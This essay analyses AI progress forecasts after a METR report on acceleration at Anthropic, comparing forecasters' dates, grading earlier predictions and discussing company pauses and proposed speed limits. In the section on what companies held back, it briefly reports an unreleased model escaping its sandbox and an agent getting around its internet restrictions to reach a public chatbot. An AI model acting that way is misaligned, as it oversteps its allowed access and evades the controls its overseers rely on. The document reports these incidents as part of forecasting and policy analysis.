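The model projects the step from an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher by tracking how AI's research taste compares with that of human researchers. Each forecaster estimates how quickly taste improves as effective compute grows, and how much more the best researchers' taste is worth than the median researcher's. All three estimate that it is worth about four times as much. Better taste yields more progress from each experiment, so effective compute grows faster, which in turn makes taste improve faster. Since August, the simulated company has also had to spend time training a new AI model before it benefits from new methods, which makes an extremely fast acceleration less likely.

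There is little evidence on how quickly research taste improves. Lifland raised his estimate in August because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, a new organisation. In preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers. But newer models still failed at METR's task of designing an evaluation, which requires a kind of taste that is much harder to score.

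### What an acceleration of 1.7 means

In November, Lifland and colleagues derived a new figure for AI-attributable acceleration, 1.7, from METR's guesses that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled and that AI causes about 80% of the increase. Dividing the doubled pace by the pace without AI gives 1.67, as before, while splitting the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. The difference between the two methods is small compared with METR's own uncertainty range of 1.2 to 2.1.

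Making progress 1.7 times as fast requires staff to become much more than 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on compute. Estimates of how much more differ. Kwa guesses that progress would double if researchers got about 3.5 times as much done. Todd's rule from the spring was that a 1.6-fold gain in productivity makes progress 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly a 40-fold uplift, ten times what it was then observing, while Redwood Research thinks a 40-fold speed-up of labour would do far more than double progress. The table assumes that each doubling of staff output raises the pace by the same percentage.

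| Whose rule | Staff output needed for a pace of 1.7 | Pace if staff output rises 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 2.6 times | 1.3 |
| Todd | 3.9 times | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | 17 times | 1.1 |

Under either Kwa's rule or Todd's, METR's estimate implies that Anthropic's staff now get about three or four times as much done as they would without AI. The figures on merged code supported an uplift of 1.3 to 3.2 times for the spring. Either the uplift rose quickly over the summer, or it was already near the top of that range in the spring, or METR's guess is too high.

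### The November dates

Lifland and colleagues then used six methods to date a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | What it assumes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Linear research taste | Progress continues at its recent pace and speeds up no further | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about its inputs |
| Self-reported uplift | Staff's estimates of their own productivity keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
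| Automation levels | The trend in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index continues | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each ECI point keeps adding more uplift than the one before | December 2027, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match METR's estimate count | February 2027 |

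The linear method is the most informative of these because it doesn't depend on a feedback loop. Even someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development any further must expect an earlier date if METR's estimate of the current pace is right and that pace lasts.

Self-reported uplift gives the latest date, even though the group suspects the staff are too optimistic. The group also thinks that assuming steady exponential growth may be too cautious, so the two possible errors push the date in opposite directions.

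The forecasters moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, which was a large shift. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### Filtering a model that got it wrong

The February 2027 date deserves the most suspicion. The model runs many simulations with different input values, and the group kept those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. February 2027 is the median date at which a superhuman AI researcher appeared in those simulations.

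In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November below 4%, so fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulations would have met that condition. In most of the simulations that met it, AI was already unusually advanced, and the median of these had AI with the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If real AI reached 1.7 by another route, such as imperfect coding agents helping more than the model assumes, these simulations match the real acceleration but not its cause, and they would be closer to powerful AI than the real world is.

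The group itself found some evidence of this problem. When it also required the simulations to show an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later, because the remaining simulations sped up less steeply. Even so, going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means the gain above 1 doubled every 3.3 months.

Filtering also treats METR's guess as a fact. Suppose the true figure is either 1.7 or 1.2, and the model gives 1.7 a 4% chance. If METR's evidence is five times as likely under 1.7 as under 1.2, the probability of 1.7 rises to 17%. The evidence would have to be 24 times as likely to make the two figures equally probable. Someone who trusts the model should therefore remain fairly sceptical of 1.7. But the surprise is also a reason to trust the model less, and Lifland and colleagues mainly reacted that way.

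They looked for the error in the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion. One of the main possibilities they identified is that the error lies in how the model treats coding by AI that falls just short of an automated coder. This fits the model's history. When the AI Futures Project introduced it in December 2025, the model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. If METR is right, that revision probably went too far.

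### Shared sources and short windows

Agreement between several methods is reassuring only if they can go wrong independently. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue had all led him to nearly the same date. He took this as some reason for more confidence, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. The group admits that it may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its views, although its members tried not to look at the results before choosing them. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before he set its inputs.

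The November methods have even more in common, because METR's estimate, the automation index and the staff surveys all draw on information from inside Anthropic. If five methods each have a typical error of 12 months and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of about five months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average has a typical error of between ten and eleven months, only slightly less than that of a single method.

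One report also changed the group's view of how actual progress compared with its *AI 2027* scenario. In August it judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, and in November it put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of it. Second Thoughts had noted that, in an earlier comparison, the group put uplift at only 17% of what the scenario predicted. AI improved in between, but such a large change also shows how uncertain the group's estimates of uplift were.

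Growth rates measured over short periods are sensitive to survey error. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 4 in March and 12 in October, so the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every 3.7 months. If each survey could be a quarter too high or too low, the doubling time could be anything from 2.5 to 7 months. From Kokotajlo's August starting point, uplift would then reach 20 in 11 to 30 months. Growth would also look faster than it was if staff became more enthusiastic between the surveys.

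Extrapolations can also give dates that are too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, that likewise combined a growth rate with a guess at the level required. She estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain, and when companies would have that much. Most of her assumptions have held up well, but her date in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late.

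### Objections to the November update

Ramez Naam thinks forecasters are extrapolating the wrong data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares METR's trend and the *AI 2027* scenario with the slower growth in the 80%-success time horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks between June and October. Starting the time-horizon calculation from his 16 minutes instead of four hours adds nearly four doublings, or about 16 months at four months each. If the doublings are slower, the delay is much longer. But the required horizon would have to change too, because a year of messy real work is harder than a year of METR's tidy tasks, and an automated coder might not need such a long horizon when it is measured on real work. His objection has less force against the November methods, most of which don't use time horizons, but it is a good reason to prefer measurements of real work to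 staff surveys.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, in a post summarised by Noahpinion, find that AI progress has sped up but that each further unit of progress requires more research spending. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, even the linear method is less cautious than it looks, because keeping up the present pace would take ever more research.

Tadepalli, the economist who tried to explain away METR's finding but ended up convinced by it, has since questioned how much it shows. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's report is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect powerful AI much later mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field, because data from those fields may be scarce. METR didn't study that step, so its report gives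 them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds this data bottleneck plausible but hasn't settled on a view.

This affects the group's forecast of a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 much more than its date for a superhuman AI researcher. If the AI researcher has a 45% chance of arriving in 2027, and then a 50% chance of leading to top-expert-dominating AI before the year ends, the chance of both is about 23%.

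Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic sped up partly because it had more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but companies use separate compute for experiments. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused 40% of the increase instead of 80%, the company would be moving at 1.6 times its earlier pace without AI, and AI would be speeding it up by a factor of 1.25. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so most of the surprise that moved the November forecasts would disappear.

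Mowshowitz comes closer to the group's position. He thinks many forecasters are now correcting for having ignored what the companies told them for months, and he questions why their forecasts should be so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's graph. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

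## Comparing the forecasts and scoring earlier ones

Published forecasts of when AI will outperform people range from 2027 to the next century. METR's assessment led forecasters to move several of these dates earlier within two weeks in November 2026. Other forecasts are months or years old and don't take the assessment into account.

### Current forecasts

Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but speaks for himself, gives the most alarming number, a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Ajeya Cotra of METR is less definite. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", and "naively" suggests that she doesn't fully accept that reading.

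Amodei's latest statement is vaguer than his January one. In an essay of 30 November, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he writes that no AI can create the next model by itself today, though one "may be capable of it in the near future". His co-founder Jack Clark had given numerical estimates for that step in May, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026).

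The later dates come mostly from older statements. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters, published its panel's dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The Metaculus dates are the crowd's median forecasts on 26 July. AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey in which AI academics gave two answers 69 years apart.

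| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Stated | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | October 2025, repeated September 2026 | A company target, not a forecast |
| Clark | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | May 2026 | – |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | 10 November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
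| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | 18 November 2026 | No deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months | 13 November 2026 | – |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | "Decent chance" within one to two years | 26 January 2026 | The trend continues |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | 16 November 2026 | No slowing down |
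| Cotra | Extreme superintelligence | Within a year, on a naive reading of some evidence | November 2026 | – |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | 10 November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 | 13 November 2026 | – |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | 27 November 2026 | – |
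| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | 27 November 2026 | – |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | 27 November 2026 | – |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | 26 July 2026 | – |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | 26 July 2026 | – |
| Karpathy | AGI | About 2035 | October 2025 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 | April to May 2026 | It happens before 2100 |
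| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050 | April to May 2026 | It happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' survey | Unaided machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | 2023 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts' survey | Machines can fully automate every occupation | Median 2116 | 2023 | No major disruption to science |

### How much of the spread is about definitions

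Much of the disagreement between forecasts, at least among people who have spoken since METR's report, comes from quoting different figures or forecasting different systems. Erdil gives a date of 2040 but also a 20% chance before 2029, so he can sound like a sceptic or a believer depending on which figure is quoted. The Metaculus crowd's two dates are four years apart because one question is about a more capable system than the other.

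Christiano's and Erdil's numbers also cover different periods. If Christiano's one in three applied to every year, the chance by the end of 2028 would be about 58%, which is close to Kokotajlo's figure. Erdil's 20% over the same two years is roughly 10% a year. Christiano's annual figure is still about three times Erdil's, and his milestone is harder. But evidence four times as likely if such AI arrives before 2029 as if it doesn't would move someone from 20% to 50%. Patel says that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed the difference was not huge, and that either probability is high enough to need a plan.

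Differences in definition explain very little of the gap between these people's forecasts and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The institute asks about AI better than a 90th-percentile professional, which is a lower bar than beating top experts, so the panel's dates should be earlier, but they are about 20 years later. The panel answered in April and May, before the Navier–Stokes result, the Riemann proof and METR's report. It would be very useful to know how far its members have moved since then, because still saying 2050 would mean they disagree about how AI progress works, while moving to 2035 would mean they had mostly been waiting for evidence.

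### Ninety percent of the code

Several of Amodei's predictions are now due or nearly due. On 10 March 2025, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026.

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. For the software industry as a whole, the prediction was wrong. Even Google, which has its own leading models, reported only 75% in April 2026. His later *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that AI models write "most of the code at major AI companies", which is a much weaker claim about a much smaller group.

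His forecast was closer for Anthropic alone. Axios reported that AI wrote 90% of the company's code in January 2026. Anthropic put the share at more than 80% of merged code in May, and its prospectus put it at more than 90% for September. Reaching 90% therefore took 10 to 18 months, depending on the count, instead of the three to six he predicted. His forecast of "essentially all" by March 2026 was also wrong for Anthropic if people still wrote up to a fifth of its merged code in May.

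The forecast was off on timing by a factor of about two or three. It was still better than most people would have made, since Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code had been in the low single digits a month before he spoke. A prediction in March 2025 that the share would reach 30% within 18 months would have sounded sensible but been much further from the truth.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

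Also in March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected powerful AI to emerge in "late 2026 or early 2027". It described such systems in nearly the same terms as Amodei's essay. Read generously, "early 2027" extends to March of that year.

With about four months left, the mathematical part looks strong, though the proof of the Riemann hypothesis also needed an expert to steer it. AI can't yet work unsupervised for weeks. In November METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, and none of the six models that Hong tested met Epoch's standard for its employees. Amodei's remark that AI can't yet build its own successor doesn't strictly settle the question, but it suggests that he doesn't think AI is a "country of geniuses" yet.

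The prediction hasn't failed yet, but it probably will. Lifland and colleagues, who are among the most bullish forecasters, give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. Their estimate for the first three months of 2027 must be much lower. The January essay had in effect already set a later date, since its range runs to January 2028.

### The whole of a software engineer's job

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of what software engineers do, end to end. That would be between July 2026 and January 2027. Dagens' *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, citing Bloomberg, reports that he said AI could replace software engineers within a year. This is a stronger claim, because a company can have AI do most of the engineering and still keep its engineers, as Anthropic has.

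"Most" might be defensible at Anthropic, where, according to the company's own index, Claude led 26% of research and development in August and did large parts of at least another 64%. "All" is clearly wrong so far, since no work on the index reached the level where AI does everything alone. OpenAI's figures are less favourable. Its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own this autumn, a success rate that would be unacceptable for a human engineer.

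In all three, Amodei is right about the direction but too early on the date, and he is furthest off when he predicts that AI will do a whole job rather than write code. He seems to see his record more favourably. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* from early 2026, he says the underlying trend has gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin would be excellent for a ten-year forecast, but it is as long as the whole period in a forecast of one to two years. He did acknowledge the uncertainty in the January essay, writing that AI "may simply not advance anywhere near as fast as I imagine" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On The Adolescence of Technology*).

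### The cautious forecasts

Cautious forecasters have an advantage in this kind of scoring because their dates are so far away. Nobody can mark Karpathy's ten-year forecast wrong before 2035. A fairer test is what these forecasters expected to happen by now.

The panels did badly on that test. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, and in July the Metaculus crowd still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. Metaculus's dates for general AI even moved later during part of 2026, which now looks like the wrong direction, though neither date has passed.

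The errors go in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) mentions a forecasting survey whose respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. The revenue error seems more serious, since many of the benchmark's tests turned out to be faulty.

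Ryan Greenblatt is the hardest of the cautious forecasters to score. He expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central guesses imply a factor of just under 1.7 for Anthropic, well above his range. But when METR included models from all developers, the total acceleration was only 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range.

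OpenAI's research, published on 18 November, also supports Greenblatt. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI released richer data than METR could. Either Anthropic has sped up far more than its closest rival, which is possible, or one of the two measurements is inaccurate. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low for Anthropic and may have been about right for the industry.

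Kokotajlo and Lifland also underestimated the pace of progress for most of the year. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo then moved his to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 in August. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should be surprised in each direction about equally often, so repeated revisions toward earlier dates suggest that he was reacting too slowly, which is Mowshowitz's complaint about the whole field. But three or four revisions are few enough that the pattern could be chance, and before 2026 the group had moved its dates later.

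### Behind schedule and five months ahead

*AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made enough numerical predictions to grade. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July, with more data, at about 75%. These are some of the results for 2025:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
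| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | The group's April 2025 model | 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory, but 0.66 times that of the graph the group first published, which contained an error |

The SWE-bench result looks the worst, since the score rose from 72% by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Flaws in the benchmark may explain much of the shortfall. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests affecting at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If those tests reject correct code, a model that had never seen the answers could not reliably score much above 84%, so it might not have been able to reach the score the scenario predicted.

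In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Stretching the scenario's timeline from April 2025 onward to match the February grade moves that period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The same calculation with the July grade gives about August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought slower growth in compute and staff would push the period later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

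In November the same group put Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario, but only on AI-attributable acceleration, or how many times faster progress is because of AI. Lifland and colleagues derived a figure of 1.7 from METR's report, and the scenario doesn't reach that figure until around April 2027. The grades average many measures of how far AI has come, so overall progress can be behind the scenario even while acceleration is ahead of it.

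At 75% of the scenario's pace, November 2026 corresponds to the scenario's June 2026. AI would therefore be helping research as much as the scenario expected for April 2027, while its abilities would be closer to those expected for June 2026. Both can be true if imperfect coding agents help more than the group had assumed, which is also the group's leading explanation for why its forecasting model failed. Alternatively, METR's estimate of uplift may be too high. Uplift was one of the measures that lagged in February, after the group cut its estimate for early 2025 so much that its estimate for the end of 2025 roughly matched its original estimate for the start of the year. Uplift is now the measure furthest ahead, and such a large change in nine months is reason for some suspicion.

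The two explanations predict different results for 2027. If Anthropic really is moving that fast, the ordinary measures should begin to catch up with the scenario within months. If they stay at 75%, the five months were probably an artefact of one estimate.

### What "no slowdown" leaves out

Lifland and colleagues, Christiano and Mowshowitz all make their dates conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, though all of them want somebody to slow it. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If companies do pause, we will never know whether his estimate of one in three was right, because it assumes no deliberate slowdown.

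Predicting what will actually happen also requires accounting for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, and a superhuman AI researcher has a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 without the slowdown and a 15% chance with it. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 15%, or 43%. These numbers are invented, but a slowdown is no longer a remote possibility, since both leading companies have held something back this year.

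#### What the companies held back

OpenAI acted first, pausing some of its frontier training in August and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause on reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy lasted two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* links this to a series of security failures, including an agent that got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and says it is unclear whether the pause is still in force.

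Late that month OpenAI also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) called the decision one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it could not trust a model's behaviour. But Hong was soon able to test GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision didn't slow the company's products for long.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One of his reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer. METR was inside Anthropic at the time, measuring a pace twice as fast as in earlier years.

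On 30 November Anthropic went further and delayed the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company wants the time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, and that it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It is moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who moved earlier. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

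Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Unlike a delay in training, which can postpone powerful AI itself, a delay in release mainly postpones when the public learns of it. The release pause would also widen the gap between internal and public models, which already makes METR's result hard to check.

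Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company's prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The blog's author believes something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 still came out on 9 November. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy them that day anyway, so the rise shows little about the delay except that investors didn't treat it as a serious problem.

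A six-week delay is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. In the simple uplift calculation, changing the doubling time from five months to ten moved the date by 16 months. The transfer of 100 people may matter more than the delay if they were doing work that AI can't yet do, because they will still be gone in the spring.

#### Governments and a speed limit

The US government has stayed with voluntary measures. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. The Associated Press reported at the time in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that he would not hold the industry back. The United States and China also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders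 and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* lists among its references.

Since October the companies have changed their position more than Washington has. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wants a law that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI published an essay the same day calling for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, and for proof of adequate safeguards before each new capability threshold. The essay proposes no role for government in enforcing these measures.

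OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Webtekno, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from letting a model reason at length. Much of the recent progress has come from longer reasoning, so a model could improve a great deal without approaching a threshold.

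Someone also has to check any limit. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received all of it, largely because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

Amodei's speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with an exemption for safety work. The cost depends on how strong the self-improvement loop is. If a new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does, waiting T days loses

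T × (1 − 1/k)

days of progress at the new pace. If each model speeds research up by 10%, a 14-day wait costs little more than a day and a 90-day wait about eight. If each model doubles the speed, they cost seven days and 45. The rule would therefore hardly affect ordinary progress and would slow an intelligence explosion considerably. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, a company could get through at most four to six generations a year if each one had to help build the next, however fast the models worked.
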